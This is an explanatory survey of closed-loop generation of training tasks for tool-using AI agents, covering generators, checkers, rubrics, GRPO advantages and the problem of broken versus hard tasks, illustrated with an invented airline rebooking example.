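# Closed-loop generation of training tasks for tool-using AI agents

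## What a closed task-generation loop is

A closed task-generation loop is a method of training AI agents in which an agent's results on practice tasks determine which tasks it gets next. The agents are language models that can call tools, for example to query a database, send a message or take a payment. After each call, they read the result and choose the next step. Training them takes thousands of practice tasks. People write these slowly, so developers often have another language model write them.

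A model can generate any number of tasks, but even a valid task may teach the agent nothing. If an agent already handles refunds without error, five hundred more refund tasks will barely improve it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Yang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) separates a task's validity from its usefulness for learning, which depends on what the agent can currently do. A closed loop measures the agent's performance and uses the results to decide which tasks to generate.

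### One round, followed through an example

In this invented example, an airline is training an agent for its service desk. The agent has one tool that searches flights and bookings, one that cancels a booking, and one that takes a payment and issues the ticket. Under the airline's rules, a change costs 40 euros plus any difference in fare, and the agent must state the total and get the customer's agreement before charging. A customer with a 180-euro ticket for Tuesday asks to fly on Thursday instead, when a seat costs 230 euros. The correct charge is 230 − 180 + 40 = 90 euros.

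The *learner* is the agent being trained. The *generator* is the model that wrote the customer's request, the booking and the fares, though in practice it may also be a prompt or a group of models with separate duties. The *environment* consists of the tools, the flight database and the airline's rules, and may be real or simulated. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) defines a task as an instruction, a starting state of the database, code that verifies completion, and a program that solves the task from that starting state. The code that verifies completion is the *checker*, which tests the outcome of an attempt. For the rebooking, it would check that the final database shows the customer with a Thursday ticket, no Tuesday ticket, and a single charge of 90 euros.

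One attempt by an agent at one task is a *rollout*, and the record of it (messages, tool calls and what the tools returned) is a *trace*. Suppose the learner finds the Thursday flight, cancels the Tuesday one, charges 230 euros instead of 90, and reports success. The checker fails this rollout because the amount is wrong. In another rollout, the learner charges the correct amount but never asks the customer first. The checker passes this one because the database is the same whether or not the agent asked. Catching the omission requires a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, and a *judge*, which is a language model that reads the trace and scores it against the rubric. Tasks can also explicitly prohibit certain actions. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), for example, an agent repairing a database may be forbidden to reboot the system.

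If the learner makes eight rollouts of a task and two succeed, the task's *solve rate* is 0.25. This rate depends on the learner as well as the task, since a stronger model might succeed all eight times. The survey *What Makes Good Agentic Data?* therefore treats a task's complexity as relative to a declared learner and the setup it runs in. If all eight rollouts fail, the task itself may be impossible, perhaps because the generator left Thursday flights out of the database. A stronger model, called a *teacher*, can then attempt the same task. If it succeeds even once, its trace proves that a solution exists and can also serve as a training example.

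After training on the rebooking and a few hundred other tasks, the learner is tested on a *diagnostic set*, which is a set of tasks kept out of training and used to find weaknesses. Scores on the training tasks would overstate its ability. Suppose it now solves 80 percent of the diagnostic tasks in which the old and new fares are equal, but 30 percent of those in which they differ. The generator is then instructed to produce more tasks that require fare arithmetic, such as rebooking two passengers in different fare classes or a customer who pays part of the difference with a voucher. This completes one *round* of generating tasks, training and testing the learner, scoring, and revising the generator.

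### Two ways of updating the learner

Supervised fine-tuning trains the learner to reproduce successful traces. The developer cuts each trace into pairs of a context s, meaning everything up to some point, and the action a that came next, whether a message or a tool call. Training then minimizes

loss(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(a | s)

where π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the learner, with weights θ, gives to that action in that context. In the rebooking task, one pair has as its context the search result showing a 230-euro fare, and as its action a message that quotes 90 euros and asks for agreement. Minimizing the loss makes that message more likely. The traces usually come from a teacher, though they need not. An earlier method called STaR, as *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) summarizes it, repeatedly trains a model on its own reasoning wherever that reasoning led to a correct answer.

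The other common method is reinforcement learning, in most recent work with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or *GRPO*, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The learner makes a group of G rollouts on the same task, and each rollout i earns a reward rᵢ from the checker, the judge or both. The reward turns into an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

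With one reward per rollout, every token (word fragment) the learner wrote in rollout i gets the same advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. In the rebooking example, two rollouts earn 1 and six earn 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

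GRPO limits the size of each update in two ways. It compares each token's probability under the new weights with its probability under the weights that produced the rollout, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow range around 1. It also adds a penalty that grows as the learner moves away from a reference copy of itself. Both methods were already used with PPO, an older algorithm that typically also needs a second network of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO doesn't need that network because it uses the group's mean reward as the estimate. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64.

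If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the task contributes nothing to the advantage-weighted part of the update, however well made it is. The method therefore needs tasks with mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on this family of methods, points out that dividing by the standard deviation favors tasks on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, since a small standard deviation inflates the advantages. In a group of eight, the absolute advantages add up to 8.0 for a task with four successes and to about 5.3 for a task with one. Without the division, the sums would be 4.0 and 1.75. The division thus raises the weight of the task with one success from 44 to 66 percent of the weight of the task with four.

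*DeepSeekMath* also describes supervised fine-tuning and GRPO in a single scheme, where the update is a sum of terms that raise the probability of text, each multiplied by a coefficient. Supervised fine-tuning uses text from a fixed collection, and its coefficient is always 1. GRPO uses text generated by the current learner, with a coefficient that varies with the advantage and can be negative. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore teach the learner something it has never done, such as asking before charging, while GRPO can only strengthen or weaken what already appears in its rollouts. A task with a solve rate of zero may thus be good material for fine-tuning, given a teacher's trace, and useless for GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward.

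An experiment in the same paper suggests why fresh data might matter. It fine-tuned a small model, of 1.3 billion parameters, on its own correct answers, sampled either once from the starting model or continually from the model as it changed. The two versions performed about equally early in training, but the continually refreshed one then did clearly better on both benchmarks. The explanation offered is that the model had moved away from the one that produced the older answers. The experiment refreshed only the answers and drew its questions from a fixed set. A closed task-generation loop extends the same reasoning to the questions, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

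### The loop and the static recipe

Written out in a notation close to that of Yang, Ping and colleagues, the whole procedure is short:

```
Start with generator state S(1) and learner θ(1).
For each round r = 1, 2, 3, ...
    1. Generate   write tasks from S(r), drop those that fail
                  verification, and keep the rest as batch D(r)
    2. Train      θ(r+1) = Train( θ(r), D(1) ∪ ... ∪ D(r) )
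    3. Measure    run θ(r+1) on the diagnostic set
                  and collect feedback F(r)
    4. Revise     S(r+1) = Revise( S(r), F(r) )
```

The generator state S is whatever determines what the generator writes. It may be a prompt, a table that sets each task type's share of the batch, or the weights of a network. In the airline example, S(1) might give a tenth of the batch to fare differences and S(2) four tenths. The feedback F can range from one solve rate per task to a written diagnosis of every failed trace. Step 2 here trains on all batches so far, which helps the learner keep earlier skills while it practices new ones. Other designs train on only the latest batch. With GRPO, steps 2 and 3 can merge, because the developer can get the feedback from the scored rollouts that training already produces.

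A loop without steps 3 and 4 is a *static recipe*, which generates tasks, filters them and trains the learner on them. It can require a working checker and a teacher's successful trace for each task, discard near-duplicates, and run for many iterations, but it doesn't feed the learner's results back to the generator. A developer can test the effect of this feedback fairly by keeping the same generator and removing only the feedback, as *Trace2World* (2026) does for agents that operate phone apps. Comparing a closed loop with somebody else's fixed dataset is much less informative, because the generators, teachers and filters will all differ too.

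The static recipe has the advantage that the developer builds the dataset once, can inspect all of it before training starts, and can reuse it for any number of learners. A closed loop has to stop to measure the learner in every round, and the tasks it produces are fitted to that one learner's history.

Generating tasks without feedback from the learner's performance is the older practice in language-model training. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) began with 175 hand-written tasks and had GPT-3 write some 52,000 further instructions, prompting it each time with eight examples from the growing pool. Near-duplicates and malformed items were filtered out, and GPT-3 was fine-tuned on the rest. An expert who checked 200 of the items found only 54 percent valid in every field, yet the model's score on a benchmark of unseen tasks, measured by overlap with reference answers, rose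 from 6.8 to 39.9. New tasks went back into the pool, but GPT-3's performance never affected what it wrote next. The idea of letting a learner's performance shape its tasks comes from automatic curriculum design in reinforcement learning. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) trained agents to find their way through mazes laid out by a second program, the adversary. Random mazes don't adapt to the agent's progress, and an adversary rewarded whenever the agent fails tends to build mazes that can't be solved. The paper's method, PAIRED, adds an antagonist that attempts the same maze, and rewards the adversary with the antagonist's return minus the agent's. Both returns are zero on an impossible maze, so the adversary is rewarded only for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the agent cannot yet. *DataEnvGym*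 (Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) brought the two lines of work together in a testbed for programs that create training data in response to a student model's weaknesses, which until then had largely required a person to read the evaluations and plan the data.

### Degrees of closure

Systems that share the name "closed loop" differ in how much of the learner's performance reaches the generator, and by what route.

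The loosest arrangement rewrites each draft task until the scores of fixed models meet a target. Suppose the draft task is to move a flight from Tuesday to Thursday, and a weak model solves it seven times out of eight. The generator revises the task, adding a second passenger and a voucher, until the weak model mostly fails and a strong one mostly succeeds. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) accepts a research question only if the strong model averages at least 0.65 on the rubric, the weak one stays below 0.5, and the gap is at least 20 points. All of this feedback arrives before training begins. When the weak model is a copy of the future learner, as it is in *Autodata*, the tasks suit the learner as it was before training. They may be too easy a few hundred training steps later, and the procedure would not detect this.

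A tighter arrangement uses the retrained learner's failures to redirect the next batch of tasks. The algorithm above and the airline example both work this way, as do the system of Yang, Ping and colleagues and the one in *CoEvolve* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The loop changes the generator's instructions but not its weights. Someone or something has to interpret the failures first, which is harder than it sounds. A learner that fails at rebooking may be bad at arithmetic or may take the right steps in the wrong order, and more rebooking tasks of the same sort might not fix either problem.

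The generator can also be trained, usually through reinforcement learning, based on how the task-solving agent performs. A simple reward for the generator would be 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the agent's solve rate on the task. The reward is 0 for a task the agent always or never solves, 0.5 for the rebooking task with its solve rate of 0.25, and 1 for a task solved half the time. *Tool-R0* (2026) uses a similar approach for tool calling. It keeps the solver fixed while training the generator with rewards aimed at the edge of the solver's ability, then trains the solver on the generated tasks. This approach needs no written diagnosis, but a solve rate alone cannot distinguish a task that is instructively hard from one that is ambiguous, so the generator gets the same reward for both.

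Some papers use "closed loop" to mean repairing data while it is being produced. *ToolLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks each draft with a verifying model, a set of rules and a parser, and returns failed drafts with specific feedback for up to three further attempts. This may well improve the data, but the feedback concerns only the correctness of the example, and the model that will train on the data plays no part in it. A practical test is whether the next batch of tasks would change if the learner were replaced by one already good at fare arithmetic. With *ToolLoop* it would not, so the method is a static recipe with a better quality check.

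## Making tasks that can be carried out and checked

A generator can target a learner's weaknesses only if its tasks work. A usable task has a starting state (everything the tools can read or change), a request, a set of tools, rules for the agent and a way to check success. These parts must be consistent. In the rebooking example, a checker that accepts only a 50-euro charge would contradict the rule that adds a 40-euro fee.

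Many generators also store a solution that the learner never sees. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), each stored task includes a hidden path of tool calls that reaches the goal. The check can also have more than one part. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts a rollout as a success only if the final database is right and the agent has given the customer the required information. For the rebooking, the database would have to show a single 90-euro charge, and the agent would have to state the 90-euro figure in a message to the customer.

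### Request first or solution first

*Forward generation* means writing the request first and then looking for a solution. In *EnvFactory* (2026), a model writes the user's request from the current state of the database, the conversation so far and a sample of tools. An agent and a simulated user then work through the request in a sandbox, and the agent's tool calls become the reference solution. A filter removes redundant calls, and another step marks the arguments whose values don't affect correctness.

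This order starts from something a customer might want. But when the agent in the sandbox fails, the developer can't tell whether the request was impossible or the agent was too weak. If the agent finishes with a wrong result, that result may become the reference answer.

*Backward generation* runs the tools first and then writes a request that the recorded trace answers. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trajectory2Task*, using the online shop of Tau2-Bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark with working tools and a database. They gave a model a customer profile, an example trace and 12 tools, chosen so that one tool's output could often serve as another's input. The model explored for up to 20 steps. They kept only traces that changed the database, handed something to a human or produced information for the customer. Another model then wrote a request that would lead an agent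 to perform the same actions, and a validity check scored the result for realism, missing or superfluous actions, and consistency between request and trace.

A trace proves that the final state is reachable, but not that carrying out the request would produce it. Of 1,000 exploratory traces, 912 passed the first filter. The summarizing model turned each into three candidate tasks: one in which the customer withholds details until asked, one in which the customer's goal changes midway, and one that the agent must not carry out. The validity check kept 1,099 of the 2,736 candidates, or 40 percent. Some of the others were unrealistic, but most were rejected after their tool calls had run successfully.

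The requests that the agent must not carry out are deliberately impossible, but they are still fair tasks because a correct response exists. If a customer wants to cancel an order that has already arrived, the agent must look up the order without calling the cancellation tool. A rollout passes if it contains every required action and no forbidden one. The best of seven models passed 57 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 2,872 successful traces from a separately generated shop. Its success rate rose from 36 to 53 percent on Tau2-Bench's own retail tasks and from 19 to 31 percent on airline tasks, which the training data did not cover.

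*Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied backward generation to real services, reached through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to language models. In an early trial, a model explored tools at random, and nearly all the tasks were single lookups because one call's output never fitted the next call's input. The researchers therefore had a model judge, for each pair of tools, whether one's output could serve as the other's input, and limited the exploration to those links. One task is to find whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and by how many years. The exploring model had already looked up both domains and found 1994 and 1997, so the reference answer is Amazon, by three years. The checker compares the learner's answer with the reference answer field by field.

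The exploration produced 9,275 candidate tasks, of which a judge accepted 5,144. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on them with GRPO raised its success rate on held-out tasks from 28.1 to 41.5 percent, and on Tau2-Bench retail from 49 to 63 percent. A human audit by Lu and colleagues weakens their claim that the reference answers are correct by construction because each records something a real tool returned. Among 50 accepted tasks, tool outputs supported every field of the answer in only 80 percent, and 78 percent had a clear request, a unique answer and a correct label. Of 50 rejected tasks, 38 percent also met all three criteria. The samples are small, but at these rates the dataset would contain about 1,100 flawed tasks, and the judge would have rejected about 1,600 good ones. Errors can arise even when a tool's output is accurate, because a model chooses which parts of it to ask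 about and writes the answer.

Firefly's realism also limits its coverage. It uses only tools that keep no state between calls and need no login, which left 240 of roughly 3,000 servers. It therefore can't generate tasks in which the agent has to change a record, such as rebooking a flight.

### Testing the checker as well as the task

A reference solution is little help if the checker is wrong. Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, therefore have the generator, which they call the challenger, write examples that the checker must reject. The challenger first explores the environment with its tools, as in backward generation. It then writes an instruction, a checking function, an example solution and three failure cases. All but the instruction are code. A version for the rebooking might look like this:

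```
Instruction     Move my Tuesday flight to Thursday. I'll pay by card.
Check           Thursday ticket exists, Tuesday ticket does not,
                and the only charge is 90
Solution        cancel(Tuesday); pay_and_issue(Thursday, 90)
Failure case 1  cancel(Tuesday); pay_and_issue(Thursday, 230)
Failure case 2  pay_and_issue(Thursday, 90)
Failure case 3  cancel(Tuesday); pay_and_issue(Wednesday, 90)
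```

A program resets the environment, runs everything, and accepts the task only if the code runs, the solution passes the check, and all three failure cases fail it. Otherwise, the challenger gets the error message and revises the task.

Few drafts pass every check. With Llama-3.1-8B as the challenger, 47.7 percent of drafts had a checking function that ran, and 9.5 percent also had an example solution that passed. Adding the failure cases to the requirements lowered the share to 5.2 percent.

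One of the researchers read 50 rollouts for each version of the procedure to see what each test contributed. Requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks, such as returning an order that doesn't exist, but it increased the number of wrong rollouts that earned a reward. Drafts whose checker passes everything survive this test, so they make up a larger share of what remains. If 4 drafts in 100 have such a checker, 6 are sound, and the other 90 fail the test, the share with useless checkers rises from 4 to 40 percent. Adding the failure cases eliminated undeserved rewards in the sample. Many impossible tasks remained, mostly because the instruction left something out, as in "Help me return one of my latest orders". The challenger knows the order number when it writes its solution, so the solution passes even though the learner can't tell which order the customer means.

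The main experiment used 800 tasks and 12,000 rollouts across four environments. Llama-3.1-8B trained on its own successful rollouts, and its average success rate on existing test tasks rose from 12.0 to 23.5 percent. Its success rate rose from 16.2 to 44.9 percent on web browsing, but only from 2.5 to 4.2 percent on airline tasks. With traces from the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the average reached 32.2 percent. The same model serves as both challenger and learner, but the method is static because the challenger's weights stayed fixed and it was never given the learner's results.

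For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also built 800 calculation tasks from hand-written examples and inspected the tasks manually. Training on these worked better than training on the challenger's 800 tasks, even though those had passed the automatic tests.

### When a language model stands in for the tools

All of these tests depend on the tools responding correctly. Real services limit the number of calls and change their answers over time, and programming a realistic substitute takes work. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to simulate the tools. Starting from 100 fields such as finance and healthcare, a model generates typical tasks and then sets of 10 to 14 related tools. When an agent calls a tool, a program checks the parameter names and types. The simulating model then checks subtler constraints, such as whether a start date comes before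 an end date, and compares the call with a record of the current state. If the call is valid, the model writes the tool's response.

Some tools are described too vaguely to simulate. The researchers sent each tool 8 to 10 test calls, some valid and some deliberately wrong, and had a judge compare the responses with the tool's description. They dropped every tool with more than one incorrect response, which reduced the collection from 85,447 tools to 73,883. Errors on valid calls occurred mainly because the description didn't specify what should happen, so the simulating model had to make it up.

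A surviving tool may still have failed one of its tests. Of all the errors, 58 percent were rejections of valid calls and only 10 percent were acceptances of invalid ones. Castellani and colleagues consider this favorable because a false rejection triggers a retry, while a false acceptance adds noise to the data unnoticed. That holds when building a dataset, but in reinforcement learning a false rejection can turn a correct rollout into a failure. In a manual check of 200 responses, the simulator was 94 percent accurate. If errors are independent, a rollout with eight calls has about a 61 percent chance (0.94⁸) of containing no simulator errors.

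SynthTools builds its tasks one call at a time. A model proposes a sequence of tools, then writes a small task and the correct call for each step. An agent attempts the step, and a check confirms that the call is right and that every argument appears in the task description or in an earlier result. Steps that fail are regenerated. A model then merges the steps into one request, such as processing the return of two products with defective screens, restocking them and refunding $649.48. The argument check catches the kind of omission that survived in the self-challenging tasks, but it covers only the separate steps, so merging them can still lose a detail. The method produced 79,925 tasks. The researchers trained three small models on about 23,000 traces that a larger model produced on these tasks, and scores rose on all the function-calling benchmarks they tried, including some built on real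 services.

Firefly avoids inventing most responses by replaying recorded ones, but this can cause false failures because the simulator returns an error when a call differs in meaning from everything in the recordings. In evaluation this happened to 35 percent of calls. An agent that takes a valid route missing from the recordings therefore gets an error. Lu and colleagues argue that this rarely affects valid calls, since two thirds of the calls in failed rollouts deviated strongly from the recordings, against 14 percent in successful ones. But the simulator's errors would produce much the same pattern, because strong deviation triggers them and an agent that keeps getting errors tends to fail.

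### Repairing drafts in stages

ToolLoop, the static recipe with a repair step, combines the two orders of generation. Zeng and colleagues first select the functions a user will need, without their arguments. A model works backward from these functions to a request, then forward from the request to calls with their arguments filled in. Each stage has its own checks. For the request, a verifying model checks whether the text supplies every value the functions require and implies no extra call. Writing the request needed the most repair, with 18 percent of the final examples retried at least once at this stage, compared with 3 percent for choosing functions and 7 percent for filling in arguments. As in Trajectory2Task, the hard part was turning a sequence of calls into a request that implies exactly that sequence.

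Repairing faulty examples seems to work better than discarding them. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of single calls and small groups of calls, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 82.1 percent before training on the generated examples. Training on unchecked examples lowered the score to 80.0. Discarding the faulty examples gave 82.6, and repairing them gave 86.4. Zeng and colleagues argue that discarding favors short requests and simple functions because complicated examples fail more often. But both versions started from the same number of drafts, so the one that discarded examples presumably trained on fewer, which may explain part of the gap.

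All of this feedback concerns the data. For example, if the verifying model detects that a request omits a date, the generator adds one. The feedback doesn't cover the learner's weaknesses, such as trouble with dates, so the next batch would be the same for any learner. ToolLoop also never runs the tools, so a correctly formatted call can still name a flight that doesn't exist.

### Hard tasks and broken tasks

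A *hard* task is one that the learner rarely solves, although correct behavior would earn the reward. A *broken* task is one where correct behavior can't earn the reward, or where incorrect behavior can. If the learner scores zero on every rollout, the score doesn't show whether the task is hard or impossible.

In a static recipe, broken tasks waste a fixed share of the training effort. In a loop that looks for failures, their share can grow. Suppose a share b of the generator's tasks is impossible, and the learner fails every rollout on a share f of the sound tasks. Among the tasks with a solve rate of zero, the impossible share is

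b / (b + (1 − b) f)

If 5 percent of tasks are impossible (b = 0.05) and the learner fails 20 percent of the others (f = 0.2), impossible tasks make up 21 percent of its failures. If the generator then imitates the failed tasks, and the imitations are impossible as often as the originals, the next round starts at 21 percent and the share among failures reaches 57 percent. Each round multiplies the odds that a task is impossible by 1/f, here 5. The problem gets worse as the learner improves. At f = 0.05, the share rises from 5 to 51 percent in one round. This calculation assumes that no check removes impossible tasks, but it explains why a generator can't simply aim for low scores.

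Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence that flawed tasks hurt training more when the learner depends on its own rewards. They compared their self-challenging method with an older one, PAE, in which the model writes tasks from the tools' documentation and then judges its own attempts. When the learner trained on all of a stronger teacher's traces, successful or not, PAE reached 30.1 percent and the self-challenging method 32.2 percent. When the learner trained on its own rewarded rollouts, PAE reached 12.9 percent and the self-challenging method 23.5 percent. The methods differ in exploration as well as in checking, so task validity may not explain the whole difference.

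SENTINEL, which does steer its generator toward failures, limits the risk by executing a reference trace before writing the request. The learner's weaknesses influence how a model words the request. If the learner keeps choosing the wrong product, for example, the request may involve several similar ones. Wang and colleagues thus make sure that the tools can reach the goal, but the wording can still be defective. Each of the usual checks leaves some such gap:

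| Check | What a pass shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution runs and passes | The tools can reach the goal | Details missing from the request; a checker that passes everything |
| The failure cases fail | The checker rejects some wrong outcomes | Mistakes the generator didn't think of |
| Every argument has a source in the request or an earlier result | The learner can find the values it needs | Requests with several valid readings; details lost in later rewriting |
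| A judge reads the request and the trace | The two look clear and consistent | Flaws the judge overlooks, in about a fifth of the accepted tasks that Lu and colleagues audited |
| A teacher solves the task from the request alone | The task as a whole is solvable | Sound tasks beyond the teacher's ability; checkers that are too lenient |

Ambiguous requests are especially hard to catch because their solve rate can be above zero. If a customer has three recent orders and asks to return "one of them", a learner that guesses will be right a third of the time. A task with that solve rate looks ideal for GRPO, which will then reinforce the lucky guesses.

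Comparing several models' results can reveal flawed tasks that the checks missed. On Firefly's 200 held-out tasks, with 16 attempts at each, the trained 4-billion-parameter model solved 57 percent at least once. Claude Opus 4.7, a far stronger model, also solved 57 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 53 percent. Many of the unsolved tasks are therefore probably broken, or have solutions that the replay simulator rejects, although Lu and colleagues attribute the trained model's ceiling to its size. During training, Firefly permanently removed tasks that the learner solved in all eight rollouts and kept those it always failed, in case it learned to solve them later. Broken tasks therefore stay in the pool and make up a growing share of it.

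A failed rollout can also make a sound task look broken. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) describes two agents serving a simulated shop customer who first wants an exchange and then a return. One agent submitted the exchange immediately, which changed the order's status and made the return impossible. With the other agent, the customer changed the request before the agent had submitted anything, and the return succeeded. A developer who looked only at the refused return might discard the task, but the earlier part of the trace shows that the agent's own action caused the refusal.

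## Scoring an agent's trace with a rubric

The shop agent that submitted the exchange too early failed because of one step, which a pass-or-fail score would not have identified. On long tasks, very different rollouts can all score zero. One learner might never find the booking, while another does everything correctly except charge 50 euros instead of 90. If every rollout fails, GRPO can't use these differences. A pass-or-fail score also misses wasted steps in successful rollouts. If a learner repeats the same search four times but completes the task, training reinforces all four searches as much as the payment.

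Checkers for business tasks are strict by design. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, define the outcome of a rollout as a product:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m

Each c is 1 if a check passes and 0 if it fails, so a single failed check makes V zero. This is a sensible way to decide whether the customer got what they asked for, but it discards which checks passed. A rubric keeps that information and can also cover conduct that the final database doesn't record, such as asking the customer before charging them.

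### Scoring one trace

SynthAgent, the system described in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, uses rubrics made of three lists: subgoals, questions the agent must ask the user, and forbidden actions. A rubric of this kind for the rebooking task might look like this:

```
Subgoals             1. Find the booking and the Thursday flights
                     2. Cancel the Tuesday ticket
                     3. Issue a Thursday ticket
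                     4. Charge 90 euros, once
Required questions   1. Which Thursday flight does the customer want?
                     2. Does the customer agree to pay 90 euros?
Forbidden            Changing another customer's booking
```

Suppose the learner finds two Thursday flights, asks which one the customer prefers, cancels the Tuesday ticket, and then issues the new ticket and charges 230 euros without mentioning a total. It has met three of the four subgoals and asked one of the two required questions. SynthAgent averages the two shares:

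score = allowed × (share of subgoals met + share of required questions asked) / 2
= 1 × (3/4 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.625

The factor "allowed" is 0 if the trace contains any forbidden action and 1 otherwise. If the learner had also changed another customer's booking, its score would have been 0 regardless of what else it did.

The penalty for breaking a rule therefore depends heavily on which list the rule is in. Failing to ask for the customer's agreement lowers the score by 0.25 here. If the rubric instead listed "charging before the customer agrees" as a forbidden action, the same omission would reduce the score to zero. One rubric in the paper puts a single rule in all three lists. The task is to produce a newsletter for an elderly resident, and the agent must not transcribe recordings longer than 90 seconds. Confirming the length is part of a subgoal and of a required question. Transcribing without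 confirmation is forbidden, so an agent that does this gets zero even if the recording turns out to be short.

The remaining weights depend on how many items each list contains. In the rebooking rubric, a missed question lowers the score twice as much as a missed subgoal. In the newsletter rubric, which has seven subgoals and five questions, a missed question lowers the score by 0.10 and a missed subgoal by about 0.07. Nobody chose these weights, and splitting one subgoal into two would change them.

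SynthAgent builds its rubrics from the workflow that a model planned when it invented the task. A teacher attempts the task four times, and another model uses the plan as a guide to extract subgoals and required questions from the teacher's traces. SynthAgent drops the task if the teacher leaves too much of the plan undone. Two or three teacher traces worked about as well as four. The subgoals are meant to allow several routes, but some in the newsletter rubric name a specific tool, so an agent that reached the same result with a different tool could lose credit.

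Partial scores help GRPO because they can give eight failed rollouts different rewards, but they also let small judging errors have a large effect on training. Suppose seven rollouts score 0.625 and one scores 0.75 because the judge wrongly credited it with a subgoal. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is small here, so that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone success among seven complete failures.

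### Steps, trees and reference reports

SynthAgent gives one score to the whole trace. Ding (2026), in *AdaRubric*, has the judge score every step. A model first reads a description of the task type and writes five dimensions, each with a weight and a description of what scores from 1 to 5 mean. For rebooking, the dimensions might include finding the right records, calculating the fare and obtaining consent. For each step k and dimension j, the judge returns a score s and a confidence c between 0 and 1. The confidence is low if the step has little to do with the dimension. By default, the scores for a trace of K steps combine as follows:

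dimension score = Σₖ sₖⱼ cₖⱼ wₖ / Σₖ wₖ, where wₖ = exp(λk / (K − 1))

A larger λ gives later steps more weight. The total is the weighted sum of the dimension scores.

As printed, the formula divides by the step weights but not by the confidences, so an irrelevant step lowers the score instead of dropping out. Suppose λ is 0 and two steps both score 5 on fare calculation, with confidences of 1 and 0.2. The dimension score is (5 + 1)/2 = 3, whereas dividing by the sum of the confidences would give 6/1.2 = 5. A trace with many searches would lose points on every dimension unrelated to the searches. Ding also offers the geometric mean of the step scores, which penalizes uneven work, and the lowest step score, for tasks where one unsafe step should decide the result.

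An agent can get a high total despite a serious failure. In one of Ding's examples, an agent scores 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning, but its total of 3.8 is above the threshold of 3.5. Ding therefore adds a filter that requires a minimum score on every dimension. SynthAgent's forbidden actions have a similar purpose. Without such a rule, an agent that searches well can pass even if it makes a payment the customer never agreed to.

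*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that research questions on the web, and it arranges the scoring criteria in a tree. Each leaf is a specific requirement, and each branch combines the scores of the leaves below it. A tree for rebooking could have branches for the tickets, the payment and the conversation with the customer. If a task has verifiable answers, each leaf passes or fails, and GPT-5 writes a program that checks the agent's answer against the whole tree.

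For open-ended reports, the tree always has the same four main branches: instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight. A model adds criteria that fit the question and proposes weights three times, and the system uses the average weights. The judge then reads the agent's report next to a reference report written by a model. It scores both from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and the weighted totals J, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, give the final score:

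score = J(agent) / (J(agent) + J(reference))

A report with a total of 0.6 scores 0.43 if the reference's total is 0.8, and 0.60 if the reference's total is 0.4. Xie and colleagues argue that reading both reports lets the judge make finer distinctions, but the score then depends on the quality of the reference. They keep a teacher's trace for fine-tuning if its report scores at least 0.475, meaning the judge gave it at least 90 percent of the reference's total.

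If the teacher fails a task with verifiable answers, Xie and colleagues show it the detailed evaluation and let it try again. Success on the second attempt shows that the task is solvable, but not that an agent could solve it from the request alone. The evaluation may have supplied a detail the request left out.

### Criteria written before or after the attempt

A developer can fix the criteria before the agent starts or let the judge add some after reading the trace. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (NorthCUA Team, 2026) fixes both the request and the conditions for completing it throughout an attempt. In one task, an agent must export a PDF of invoices with the overdue ones highlighted. A model with its own tools then inspects the trace and the files the agent left behind. An agent that exports the PDF without highlights fails, because nobody can relax the conditions to fit its output.

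Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, write part of the rubric after the attempt. Their method is for tasks without a checker. The judge, GPT-5.4, first writes criteria from the instruction alone. It then reads each of the six rollouts in a GRPO group and adds criteria for the subgoals and mistakes that it finds. After merging duplicates, it marks every rollout as passing or failing each criterion, or marks the criterion as not applicable. The method drops any criterion that no rollout failed, and scores each rollout on the rest:

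score = (passes − fails) / (passes + fails)

Suppose five criteria remain: find the Thursday flight, cancel the Tuesday ticket, issue the Thursday ticket, charge 90 euros, and get the customer's agreement before charging. The rollout that charges the correct 90 euros without first asking the customer passes the first four and fails the last, so its score is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6.

The judge also names the steps responsible for each verdict, and DRACO uses them to decide which parts of the trace to reinforce or discourage. For each step, it calculates Q, the share of verdicts naming that step that are passes. If the whole rollout has a positive advantage, the step's weight w is Q. If the advantage is negative, w is 1 − Q. The advantage for every token in step j is then

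aⱼ = A × N wⱼ / (nⱼ Σₖ wₖ)

where A is the rollout's ordinary advantage, nⱼ is the number of tokens in the step and N is the number in all steps. Suppose two of the other five rollouts made the same mistake, and the remaining three gave up without finding a flight or changing anything. Those three fail the first four criteria, and the fifth doesn't apply to them because they charged nothing, so they score −1. With three scores of 0.6 and three of −1, the rollout that never asked has an advantage of A = 1.

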